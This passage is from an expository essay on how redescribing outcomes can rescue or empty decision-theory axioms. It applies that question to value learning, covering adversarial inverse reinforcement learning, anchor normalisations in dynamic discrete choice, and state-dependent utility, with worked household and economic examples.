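The guest who leaves the last apple violates property α only if an apple is the same outcome whether or not it is the last one. If the onlooker treats "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different outcomes, the guest never rejects anything she would otherwise have picked. He can explain away any apparent inconsistency by including the state of nature, the menu or the person's whole history in the description of the outcome. But if he may do so without limit, no choices can count against his hypothesis. Philosophers have therefore looked for rules about which distinctions a description may draw.

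### Making a cycle consistent

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences violate *transitivity*, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

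No utility function over the three holidays fits these choices, but one does fit if staying at home is split into two outcomes according to which holiday he turned down.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

Maurice has a sensible reason for the split, but the method doesn't require one. Filipović's other character, Herb, is buying shares and cares only about his return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because his feelings about Fiat change with the company he compares it to. The same four numbers make Herb's preferences consistent if we split Fiat instead of home.

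The method also works for longer cycles and larger menus. If every outcome includes the menu it came from, the onlooker can assign 1 to whatever the person picked and 0 to everything else, so transitivity rules out nothing. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that without constraints on outcomes the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

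### Utility over whole histories

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point about utility functions over whole histories. He was responding to the argument that highly capable AI systems will maximise expected utility, because agents that don't will lose resources for nothing. For example, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it will have the fruit it started with and three pence less. Some people concluded from this argument that capable systems would pursue goals in the world.

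Shah replied that every agent maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let π(h) be the action the agent's policy picks next. Then define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows its policy gets 1 at every step, the maximum. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is 10, and departing from the policy at any step would lower that. This construction is the action-rewarding rival with a memory added. It fits the fruit trader, who on this account wanted to trade in a circle and was willing to pay three pence to do it. It also fits a robot that only twitches. So maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system has goals in any ordinary sense.

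*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that this argument is technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs. An onlooker may find a utility function that fits an incoherent agent's behaviour. If Herb wants only the highest return, his choices are a mistake, even though the four numbers fit them.

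Grace's reply is a good answer to the claim that coherence is an empty requirement, but it doesn't help an onlooker who sees only Herb's choices. The onlooker would need to know Herb's real aim before calling the choices a mistake, and that aim is what he is trying to infer.

Another reply is based on how AI systems are trained. If developers reward a system for the results it achieves, training will tend to eliminate habits like trading in circles. This is a reason to expect such a system to care about results, but it depends on knowing how the system was trained and doesn't follow from the system's choices.

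We could also allow only utility functions that depend on the current environment state. The fruit trader would then have paid three pence and gained nothing. But this would exclude anyone who cares how a situation came about. For example, a chess player may want to win without cheating, but a function of the final position alone can't distinguish an honest win from a dishonest one.

### Savage's reply to Aumann

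Savage answered Aumann by treating $50 as a different prize depending on how the operation went, so Mr. Smith can value the two prizes differently without violating P3 or P4. Formally, each outcome becomes a pair (x, s) of a sum of money and a state of nature, and Savage's theory applies to acts that yield such pairs.

Baccelli objects that most of these acts are impossible. Savage's theory requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of nature. With two states, success and failure, and two sums of money, $0 and $50, there are 2 × 2 = 4 acts. After the redescription there are four outcomes, and so 4 × 4 = 16 acts, but only the original four are possible. Some of the other twelve yield "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Every act that yields the same outcome in both states is impossible, and P3 relies on such acts to define which outcomes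 are better.

The theory needs the impossible acts to separate belief from utility. Let p be Mr. Smith's probability of success, G his utility for "$50 and she lives" and B his utility for "$50 and she dies". Suppose he could choose between letting things take their course and swapping the results, so that his wife would live if the operation failed and die if it succeeded. The difference in expected utility would be

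$$[pG + (1-p)B] - [pB + (1-p)G] = (2p-1)(G-B).$$

If he wants her to live, he should let things take their course when p is above one half. The calculation is the same as with the weather tickets, but the prize is his wife's life. Nobody can offer him that choice, though. With only the four possible acts, an onlooker can still assign a higher probability to success and lower the utilities that go with it, just as before the redescription.

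Baccelli also objects that the redescription makes state-dependent utility impossible to express. P3 and P4 are supposed to be conditions that a person might violate. If every outcome includes its state of nature, no real choice can show that someone values the same outcome differently in two states, because no possible outcome occurs in both. Economists who study insurance need to say that someone values money differently when she is ill. Baccelli objects only to using the pairs as the outcomes in a second application of Savage's theory, not to the pairs themselves.

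Since reward functions in IRL vary with the environment state anyway, a learner with an unrestricted reward class has already made Savage's move.

### Broome's requirements of indifference

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, Broome proposed limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them could rationally justify preferring one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. The onlooker can impose the same limit by distinguishing outcomes as finely as he likes but requiring the person to be indifferent between any two that have no justifier between them. Broome calls such a requirement a *rational requirement of indifference*.

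Broome counts a difference as a justifier if it affects how good the outcome is. If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, this makes staying at home worse, so Maurice is rational. Herb presumably isn't, because offering Volkswagen alongside Fiat doesn't make Fiat a worse investment.

This limit conflicts with a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. Moderate Humeans think that no preference is irrational by itself, and that rationality requires only consistency among a person's preferences. Under a requirement of indifference, a single preference can be irrational however well it fits with the rest. Humeans therefore object that Broome has brought values into what should be a theory of consistency.

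In *Can a Humean be Moderate?* (1993), Broome uses the conflict to argue against the Humeans. Without requirements of indifference, redescription can make any choices consistent, so the demand for consistency rules out nothing. Broome writes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean" (quoted in Mamou 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*).

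Mamou defends the Humean by separating the task of describing everything a person cares about from the task of testing her preferences for consistency. Decision theory does only the second and takes the description as given. Maurice's preferences are irrational if the three holidays are a complete description of his options, but not if cowardice belongs in the description. Mamou wants a separate theory to settle which description is right. This may save the Humean, but a value learner can't take the description as given, because it has to find out what the person cares about.

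Filipović thinks Broome's principle is circular in difficult cases. Suppose that if Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to see real ones. This feeling is a justifier if it makes staying at home worse. But to know whether it does, we first have to decide whether Maurice can reasonably distinguish the two ways of staying at home, which the principle was supposed to tell us. And if feeling silly counts, it is hard to explain why Herb's dislike of Fiat doesn't.

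### Letting the person decide

In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier instead distinguishes outcomes by the person's actual preferences, so two outcomes are different if and only if she prefers one to the other. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares that mountaineering was the alternative to staying at home. If Maurice just hadn't noticed that his choices formed a cycle, those choices are irrational, even though someone else could have had a good reason for making them.

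Maurice's answer has to cover choices that nobody could offer him. The four utilities imply that he prefers "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. But if he were choosing between home and mountaineering, staying at home would mean turning down mountaineering, not Rome. If each of the three holidays comes in two versions, one for each alternative he might turn down, there are six outcomes and fifteen pairs to compare. He could face only three of those pairs as choices.

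Mamou doubts that a single question of this kind is enough. His character Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for her the odd comparison is between home and Rome. She feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Asking her whether staying at home is more cowardly when she could have gone mountaineering would miss her reason. Dreier could ask about every comparison the alternatives might affect, but Mamou thinks this demands too much of someone who just wants to choose a holiday.

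Philip Pettit proposes that outcomes differ when they differ in some property that the person likes or dislikes, such as being cowardly. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate rule, because the properties she likes are her reasons for preferring one outcome to another. Of the three proposals, they favour Dreier's, and would use Broome's only as a charitable guess when it is impractical to ask the person. Such a guess can be wrong, since someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake may be polite or may have misjudged the sizes.

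### Whether redescription rescues the axioms

Baccelli and Mongin also object that a redescription often protects an axiom only by leaving it with nothing to apply to, and this objection holds even if everyone agrees on which distinctions to allow. Once the guest's outcomes include the menu, her two menus have no outcome in common, so property α holds but places no constraint on her choices. Baccelli and Mongin would prefer a description under which the axiom predicts her choices. To see whether this is possible, they work out what follows from applying each redescription to the whole problem.

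They use a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. An urn contains 100 numbered balls, and someone will draw one. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B, because A guarantees a fortune, but D over C. This violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two acts yield the same outcome in some event, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that outcome is. A and B pay the same on balls 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven balls, A is identical to C and B to D. So under the principle, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

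Defenders of the principle redescribe what happens on ball 11. Someone who chose B gets "nothing, with regret", because she gave up a certain 100 million. Someone who chose D gets "nothing, without regret", because she would probably have won nothing anyway. The two outcomes now differ, so the principle no longer applies. In 1968 the statistician Howard Raiffa complained that with this flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero".

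Baccelli and Mongin point out that this redescription is incomplete. If regret comes from comparing a prize with what the other option would have paid, then someone who chose A should also feel regret on balls 1–10, where she missed out on 500 million. Once every cell includes regret, the regrets under A match those under C, and the regrets under B match those under D. The standard theories of regret therefore satisfy the sure-thing principle but can't explain why anyone would choose both A and D.

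Disappointment explains the choices, but regret does not. A disappointed person compares her prize with what the same option might have paid on other balls. The average prize is 139 million for B and 50 million for D, so winning nothing is more disappointing under B. But this makes the value of a prize on one ball depend on the prizes on the others, which violates the sure-thing principle. Regret is consistent with that principle.

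They find that redescription works better in one case, Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Ellsberg would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Theorists can derive both by separating uncertainty about what the urn contains from uncertainty about which ball comes out. The sure-thing principle then holds for each kind of uncertainty separately, but expected utility no longer holds for the two combined. This version succeeds by redescribing the states of nature instead of the outcomes, and by changing the theory it was meant to protect.

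The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, commenting on their paper, says he would try to keep the simple expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function instead, though he accepts that this may be inconvenient for some purposes. His approach is the closest of these to IRL, where the modeller usually keeps the rule that people maximise expected reward and restricts the reward class.

### The smallest memory that preferences require

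Broome's principle requires someone to judge which differences could matter. A different approach is to keep a distinction only if the person's own preferences depend on it. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives an exact version of this for people whose preferences may depend on everything that has happened to them. It treats two histories of the same length as equivalent when

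- both end in the same environment state,
- the person is indifferent between following any given plan after one history and following it after the other, and
- the same is true after any next step that extends both histories in the same way.

Suppose a woman enjoys coffee less if she also had some the day before, and nothing else about the past matters to her. After ten days of having coffee or not, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, which fall into two groups according to whether she had coffee on the last day. Haskell proves that, under certain conditions, groups formed in this way are the smallest memory that can be added to the environment state to evaluate her plans one step at a time.

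This removes distinctions that make no difference to her, but it keeps a senseless distinction if she cares about it. Suppose another woman enjoys coffee only if the number of cups she has ever drunk is even. Her 1,024 histories also fall into two groups, odd and even, so her strange preference requires no more memory than the ordinary one.

The construction also needs more evidence than choices provide. Choices can reveal which plan a person prefers given her actual past, but Haskell's second condition also involves comparisons between pasts, such as whether she would rather follow the same plan after a traumatic history or after an elating one. Choices can't reveal these comparisons because nobody can choose her own past. Haskell includes them because, without further assumptions, a person's preferences after one history needn't be related to her preferences after another.

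### Testing the rules on two rivals

Under the context-split rival, the woman in the kitchen wants to sort on the sixty observed evenings and mix on all others, so the rival depends on a distinction between dates. Broome's principle excludes it if a bare date is never a reason to prefer one outcome to another. The principle can still allow for someone who does no housework on the sabbath, because the sabbath is more than a date to her. A rule based only on the pattern of her choices could not make that exception in advance.

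Haskell's construction doesn't exclude the rival. It merges only histories of the same length, and it lets preferences differ from one time step to the next. If each evening is one step, the step number shows whether the evening is among the first sixty, so the rival needs no memory.

A cruder behavioural rule does better here. It allows a learner to use a distinction only if the recorded choices can't be explained without it. She sorted on all sixty evenings, so the learner has no need to distinguish between dates and predicts that she will sort on the sixty-first. But it will also miss real exceptions that the record doesn't include. Sixty evenings contain at least eight Saturdays, so the record would show a habit of resting on the sabbath, but probably not a habit of resting on Christmas Day.

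Even this rule depends on the learner's vocabulary. Suppose the learner's basic categories of action were "sort up to day sixty and mix afterwards" and the reverse. If she kept sorting on day sixty-one, it would classify that as a change in her behaviour. Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty about induction in general.

The action-rewarding rival is harder to exclude because it draws few distinctions. It rewards sorting but not mixing, and any explanation of her behaviour has to treat those two actions differently somehow. The crude rule therefore allows it, and so does Haskell's construction, since someone who values sorting for its own sake doesn't need to remember the past.

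More data of the right kind would help, though not by showing what she remembers. Suppose a letter from the council announces that the two containers have swapped purposes, and she swaps containers too. Under the sensible hypothesis, the letter changed her beliefs, while under an action-rewarding hypothesis fitted to the new record, it changed which container she likes using. Both hypotheses have to distinguish histories with the letter from histories without it. Haskell can split a person's memory into a part for beliefs and a part for tastes, but only under additional conditions on how the two interact.

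Broome's principle can exclude the action-rewarding rival if it requires her to be indifferent between two containers that lead to the same place. This seems reasonable for rubbish, but as a general rule about actions it would be wrong for anyone who cares how she achieves a result. Someone may prefer keeping a promise to breaking it even if everything else turns out the same. The requirement has to apply to containers and not to promises, and we can't tell from her sorting record where to draw that line.

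### Who decides what must not matter

A value learner can use requirements of indifference only if someone supplies them. A programmer could list them, for example by stating that dates and the colours of containers never matter. Each item is a restriction, so it can be false of a particular person. The programmer could allow for exceptions by writing that dates don't matter unless something she cares about happens on them, but the learner could apply that rule only after learning what she cares about.

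Dreier suggests that the person could supply the list herself, which avoids imposing someone else's values on her. But Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this works outside simple cases. Someone facing Allais's choices could say she was afraid of regret, but we still wouldn't know how finely she distinguishes one way of winning nothing from another. She would also have to answer questions about choices she could never face.

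Filipović would avoid needing such a list by giving up fine distinctions altogether. Outcomes would stay coarse, and requirements such as transitivity would apply only in some areas of life. A learner could then expect consistency from an investor like Herb without expecting it from a dinner guest. But someone would still have to say where the requirements apply, and that also depends on what people care about in each area.

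Requirements of indifference presuppose some of the values that the system is supposed to learn, but they needn't presuppose most of them. Suppose an outcome has ten features, each either present or absent, which makes 1,024 possible outcomes. If a programmer correctly rules out seven of the features as irrelevant, the learner has only eight kinds of outcome to rank. But it still has to learn her preferences among those eight, and there are 40,320 ways to rank them without ties.

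The sensible hypothesis and its belief-compensated rival both need the distinction between recycling and landfill, and they disagree only about which she prefers. Any requirement of indifference that excludes the rival therefore excludes the sensible hypothesis too.

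## Requiring the reward to stay the same across contexts

A programmer who lists irrelevant features one by one will probably forget some. It would be simpler to require that a person value things the same way in every context. Savage's state-independent utility imposes this requirement across states of nature, and a learner could restrict its reward functions in the same way.

Researchers can't fully apply this requirement in IRL because rewards have to vary with the environment state, so they use partial versions. Some let the reward depend on the environment state but not on the action. Others let it depend only on a short list of features, or fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every environment state.

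### Rewards that ignore the action

The best-known result about rewards that ignore the action comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In adversarial IRL, a classifier learns to tell an expert's steps from those of a learning agent, and the agent changes its policy until the classifier can't. The classifier gives each step a score of the form

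$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The h terms are a potential, like Φ in potential shaping. The hope is that they will account for the value of the future, leaving g as the person's reward.

Fu and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the environment state, and that the learner considers only such rewards. They argue that, under a condition on the dynamics, any such reward that produces the observed policy equals the true reward plus a constant, so it gives the right policy under any other dynamics. They also prove a converse, that a learned reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the environment state.

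To see why this removes shaping, suppose each action has only one possible result. If the reward can't depend on the action, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) must be the same whatever the person does in s, so Φ must be equal at every environment state she could reach from s in one step. The woman in the kitchen can make tomorrow's kitchen clean or smelly, so the two states must have the same potential, and shaping can only add a constant to the reward.

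The condition on the dynamics, *decomposability*, extends this argument to the whole environment. Two environment states are linked if some environment state can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition requires a chain of links between every pair. It fails if the environment state includes the date, because Tuesday's kitchens can follow only from Monday's, and Wednesday's only from Tuesday's, so no chain connects Tuesday's kitchens to Wednesday's.

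Kang points out that links are not enough if actions have uncertain results. Suppose someone can always choose between a plum and a ticket that is equally likely to win her an apple or a pear. All three fruits are linked, because any of them could come next. Her choices show how she ranks the plum against the average of the other two, but adding 5 to the reward for apples and subtracting 5 from the reward for pears would leave those choices unchanged. If a shop then let her pick any fruit, an onlooker wouldn't know whether to expect an apple or a pear. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes cases where decomposability holds but the method fails, and proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead.

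The restriction helped in Fu and colleagues' simulations. In random environments with 16 states and four actions, a learner restricted in this way recovered the true reward. A learner whose rewards could depend on the action recovered a shaped version, and a policy trained on that version did little better than random behaviour once the transition probabilities changed. In another test, a four-legged robot learned to run from demonstrations, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A robot trained on the learned reward turned round and crawled with its back legs, scoring 130. A copied policy scored −59, and training on the true reward scored 316.

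### When the action matters too

The woman who empties her bin doesn't fit these assumptions. She likes a clean kitchen (1 each evening) but dislikes the chore (−0.5). In either kitchen, emptying the bin is worth 0.4 more to her than leaving it.

A learner that ignores actions can still explain this. If a clean kitchen is worth only 0.44 more than a smelly one and emptying carries no penalty, then emptying is better by 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.4, as observed. The learner has subtracted her dislike of the chore from her liking for the result, so it would find no advantage in offering to do the chore for her.

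Her behaviour could have refuted this restriction. Emptying the bin leads to the same state from a clean kitchen as from a smelly one, so under a reward that ignores actions, its advantage must be the same in both. If she had preferred emptying by 0.4 in the clean kitchen and by 0.6 in the smelly one, no such reward would have fitted her behaviour.

Shaping becomes possible again if the reward can depend on the action. For any potential h, the learner can subtract γh(s′) − h(s) from the action's reward without changing the score. *Identification Boundary*, a documentation page for the software package econirl, reports a test with action-dependent rewards in which adversarial IRL failed all eight checks. The policy it produced was 0.40 away from the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. The page recommends a newer variant that sets the rewards of an anchor action and one final environment state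 to zero.

### Fixing a number in every environment state

Recent papers that combine IRL with dynamic discrete choice generalise the anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) requires that

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,R(s,a) = g(s)$$

in every environment state s. The modeller chooses μ, a set of weights on the actions, and g, the weighted average reward that they must have. (This g is unrelated to the one in adversarial IRL.) Putting all the weight on one action and setting g to zero gives the usual anchor. Equal weights and g = 0 make the rewards in each environment state add up to zero.

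With μ and g fixed, exactly one reward function fits a given noisy policy. To find it, the learner starts with the logarithm of the policy, which is the noisy version of the action-rewarding rival, and solves an equation for the potential that makes the reward's averages under μ equal g. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the same kind of constraint and shows how to put confidence intervals on the results.

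The table applies several assumptions to the woman's behaviour. All the reward functions in it make emptying the bin better by 0.4 in both kitchens. The last column is for the case where the drains block, and emptying the bin therefore gets rid of the smell only one time in four.

| Assumption | Clean, empty | Clean, leave | Smelly, empty | Smelly, leave | Advantage of emptying after the drains block |
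|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true rewards) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.275 |
| Reward ignores the action | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Leaving the bin is worth 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The two actions average 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

She would usually stop emptying the bin, since a one-in-four chance of a clean kitchen isn't worth the effort. But all three assumptions predict that she would usually carry on. The last two imply that she enjoys emptying bins and doesn't care how her kitchen smells.

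Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust called the same assumption far from innocuous. The disagreement is mostly about what the reward will be used for. Both of these recent papers prove that if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, every reward function that fits a noisy policy gives the same difference in value between any two policies. Someone who only wants to compare cleaning routines in the present kitchen can therefore use any row of the table. The 2025 paper says that recovering the reward exactly matters for making predictions under new dynamics or a new discount factor, and for interpreting the reward itself. For those purposes the anchor is a restriction, and her behaviour can't refute it.

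Sometimes a modeller has evidence for the number. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could show the average reward of that care for each kind of patient.

### Why the choice of anchor matters later

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a formula that shows where the prediction goes wrong. Let R_J list the reward of the anchor action J in each environment state, and let R_a do the same for another action a. Then

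$$R_a = A_a R_J + b_a, \qquad A_a = (I-\gamma F_a)(I-\gamma F_J)^{-1}.$$

F_a and F_J are the matrices of transition probabilities after actions a and J, I is the identity matrix, and b_a depends on the observed choices and the dynamics. An observer can assume any values for R_J, and A_a determines how the other rewards must change to keep the predicted behaviour the same.

Suppose he corrects the reward for leaving a clean kitchen from 0 to its true value of 1. The formula then adds 0.1 to the reward for emptying when the kitchen is clean and subtracts 0.9 from it when the kitchen is smelly. These changes turn the table's "leaving is worth 0" row into the true rewards.

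After the drains block, F_a and A_a both change. To cancel the same correction, he would now have to add 0.775 in a clean kitchen and subtract 0.225 in a smelly one. The true rewards are 0.675 short of these amounts in both kitchens, so the advantage of emptying is 0.4 − 0.675 = −0.275. If A_a had stayed the same, his mistake about the anchor would still have cancelled out. Two papers published in 2014 established that when only the transition probabilities change, the prediction is identified only under restrictive conditions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues write these conditions as A_a staying the same for every action.

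### A shop with no resale value

Economists often estimate reward functions to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has been so high for so long that past data contain little evidence of what a cut would do. A team of economists estimated drivers' preferences and predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

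Data on when firms enter and leave a market don't separate the cost of entering, the fixed cost of staying and the money a firm recovers when it closes. Most researchers set one of these to zero, usually the money recovered. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, found that this kind of assumption can reverse the sign of an estimated effect in predictions about firms.

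Suppose a woman decides each year whether to have a shop. All amounts are in thousands of pounds, and γ is 0.9. Opening costs 10, and she earns nothing in the first year. After that, she can keep the shop, which makes 2.5 a year before fixed costs of 1, or sell it for 10.

An economist who assumes the shop owner can't sell the building has to explain why she opens the shop so readily. He concludes that opening costs her only 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. To explain why she sometimes closes a profitable shop, he also subtracts 1 from her yearly profit, the annual cost of having 10 tied up in the building. A colleague who assumes zero fixed costs makes the opposite adjustments.

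| Account | Cost of opening | Resale value | Yearly profit | Gain from opening and selling a year later | Same, with 10% off the cost of opening | Chance she keeps the shop if floods begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 10 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 40% |
| Resale value set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.9 | 85% |
| Fixed costs set to 0 | 19 | 20 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.9 | 21% |

If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, all three accounts predict that each year she keeps an open shop with probability 86% and opens a new one with probability 59%. They also predict the same effect from a fixed grant of 1 towards opening, which would let her break even by opening a shop and selling it a year later. But they predict different effects from a 10% subsidy, because each applies the percentage to a different cost. With fixed costs set to zero, the subsidy seems to make it profitable to open and sell shops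 over and over. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found this exaggerated turnover in their simulation.

The estimated cost can also have the wrong sign. If the shop resold for 12, the economist who ignored resale would put the cost of opening at 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8. A policy that halved this "cost" would make opening less attractive.

The last column adds a one-in-ten chance each year that a flood destroys the shop if it is open, and she can't insure it. She could now lose a building worth 10, so she usually sells. The economist who set the resale value to zero thinks she has almost nothing to lose and expects her to stay.

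Data have contradicted these zeros. Kalouptsidi used prices of new and demolished ships to show that entry costs and scrap values vary dramatically with market conditions. She and her co-authors also used American farmland prices to test and reject an earlier model that set some of the costs of switching crops to zero. The earlier model and their own made the same prediction about how land use would respond to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted opposite effects from a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax.

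Kalouptsidi and colleagues classify a wide range of predictions in this way. If the rest of the environment stays the same, the effects of removing an option or changing rewards by known amounts are predictable. The effect of adding an option is predictable only if the new option's rewards and dynamics are suitable combinations of those of existing options. A compost container would give the woman a new option, so predicting what she will do with it requires this condition to hold. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), when several people respond to one another, even the effect of adding a known amount to rewards is not identified, because other people's behaviour is part of each person's environment and changes too.

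### Rewards built from listed features

Listing the features that the reward depends on can recover some of the lost predictions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider rewards with two parts. One depends on things the person controls, such as whether she has a shop, and the other on measured outside conditions, such as demand for what she sells. If those conditions vary enough, an economist can learn from the data how her reward responds to them, although the first part remains ambiguous. He can then predict how she would react to more volatile demand, even though this changes the dynamics. He still can't predict her reaction to floods, which change what happens to the shop itself.

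This works only if the list is right. In the kitchen, a programmer might allow the reward to depend only on whether the material is recycled and how much effort sorting takes. That rules out the context-split rival, because the date isn't on the list. But if the woman also cares about her neighbours' opinion, the learner has to attribute the effect of that concern on her choices to recycling or effort, and it will make mistakes when the neighbours move away.

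### Illness and the value of money

The strongest objection to always requiring the reward to stay the same across contexts is that some people's values do depend on context. Economists have studied the case of illness most closely. A sick person may get less out of money because she can't travel or enjoy a good meal, or more because she needs help at home.

In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (2013), Amy Finkelstein, Erzo Luttmer and Matthew Notowidigdo published an estimate based on a survey that asks the same older Americans over many years whether they were happy for much of the past week. They limited the comparison to people who had health insurance and no longer worked, so that illness would have little effect on what those people could afford. They then compared how much happiness richer and poorer people lost as they developed chronic diseases.

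Suppose richer people score 10 points higher on happiness than poorer people when both are healthy, but only 8 points higher when both are ill. Extra money then adds 20% less happiness during illness. The study estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases was associated with a 10–25% fall in the marginal utility of consumption, which is the value of a little extra spending.

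The method uses reported happiness to measure utility, so the estimate would be wrong if illness changed how people answer the question, and did so differently for rich and poor. Later studies used other evidence. In 2020, John Ameriks and colleagues found that older people put a high value on having money if they come to need long-term care. In 2024, Richard Blundell and colleagues concluded from older Americans' spending that a decline in health reduces the marginal utility of consumption. These results are compatible, since illness may make money worth less for holidays and more for nursing. Both contradict the assumption that health doesn't affect how much money is worth to people.

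Ignoring an effect of this size would distort what a learner infers. Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of falling ill, knows it, and can buy insurance at a fair price. Her utility is the logarithm of her spending, multiplied by 0.8 if she is ill. She will buy enough insurance to spend 80% as much in illness as in health. A learner that assumes her utility is the same whether or not she is ill would expect her to spend equally, so it infers that she believes the chance of illness is only 17%. A robot using the learned utility and the correct probability would buy her more insurance than she wants.

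### Banning only certain differences

A weaker restriction is a requirement of indifference for each of a few named features, such as the date. Let d be the date and x everything else about the environment state. The restriction is then

$$R\bigl((x,d),a,(x',d')\bigr) = R\bigl((x,e),a,(x',e')\bigr)$$

for any dates d, d′, e and e′. This excludes the context-split rival but allows money to be worth less to someone who is ill, because her health is part of x.

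The learner does need a record of her health. Suppose the woman sorts her rubbish for sixty evenings, then falls ill and mixes it for twenty. If the learner has data on the illness, it can infer that sorting is worth less to her when she is unwell. If it has only the dates, which it is not allowed to use, the data show someone who sorts 75% of the time. At β = 1, it estimates that sorting is worth about 1.1 more than mixing, and predicts the same 75% whether she is sick or well.

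A list of irrelevant features may still omit one, such as the newspaper's front page. A list of relevant features avoids this problem, but it excludes any real preference the programmer forgot. The sixty evenings give no evidence about which omission is more likely.

Another option is to let context change how much the woman cares about an outcome, but not which of two outcomes she prefers. Savage's P3 is a similar condition on prizes. We can apply this rule to recycling and landfill without listing contexts. It excludes a woman who wants recycling for sixty days and landfill afterwards, whether the change depends on the date or the newspaper. It allows the effect of illness that Finkelstein and her colleagues estimated, because extra money is still worth having when someone is ill.

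The rule would wrongly exclude the ascetic Mr. Smith, who finds money a burden after his wife's death. It would also allow a rival reward function in which the woman almost stops caring about recycling after the sixtieth evening. A robot that learned this function would still recycle when it was easy, but would give up if it took any effort.

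## Observing choices under varied influence and in varied environments

A record of ordinary evenings in one kitchen can't show whether the woman enjoys emptying the bin or only wants the clean kitchen that follows. Fixing part of the reward in advance gives an answer, but it may be the wrong one. An onlooker can sometimes do better by collecting different data. Economists have studied people who can influence which state of nature occurs, and machine-learning researchers have studied people who pursue the same goal in several environments. Either kind of data removes much of the ambiguity, as long as something about the person stays the same while her situation changes.

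### An archer who can aim

Savage assumed that people can't influence the state of nature. Jacques Drèze argued in 1961 that if they can, which economists call *moral hazard*, an observer can separate their beliefs from their utilities.

Take an archer with one arrow to shoot. She thinks she will hit the target with probability 0.8 if she aims at it, and 0.2 if she aims wide. Either aim is equally easy, and nobody can see which she has chosen. A pound is worth 1 to her if she hits and only 1/2 if she misses, because she will be too upset to enjoy it. If a bet pays her £x for a hit and £y for a miss, its value to her is

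- 0.8x + 0.1y if she aims at the target,
- 0.2x + 0.4y if she aims wide.

She aims at the target unless the prize for a miss is more than twice the prize for a hit. Her aim is hidden, but her choices between bets show when it changes. While she aims at the target, she values an extra £1 for a hit as much as an extra £8 for a miss. When she aims wide, she values it only as much as an extra 50p for a miss.

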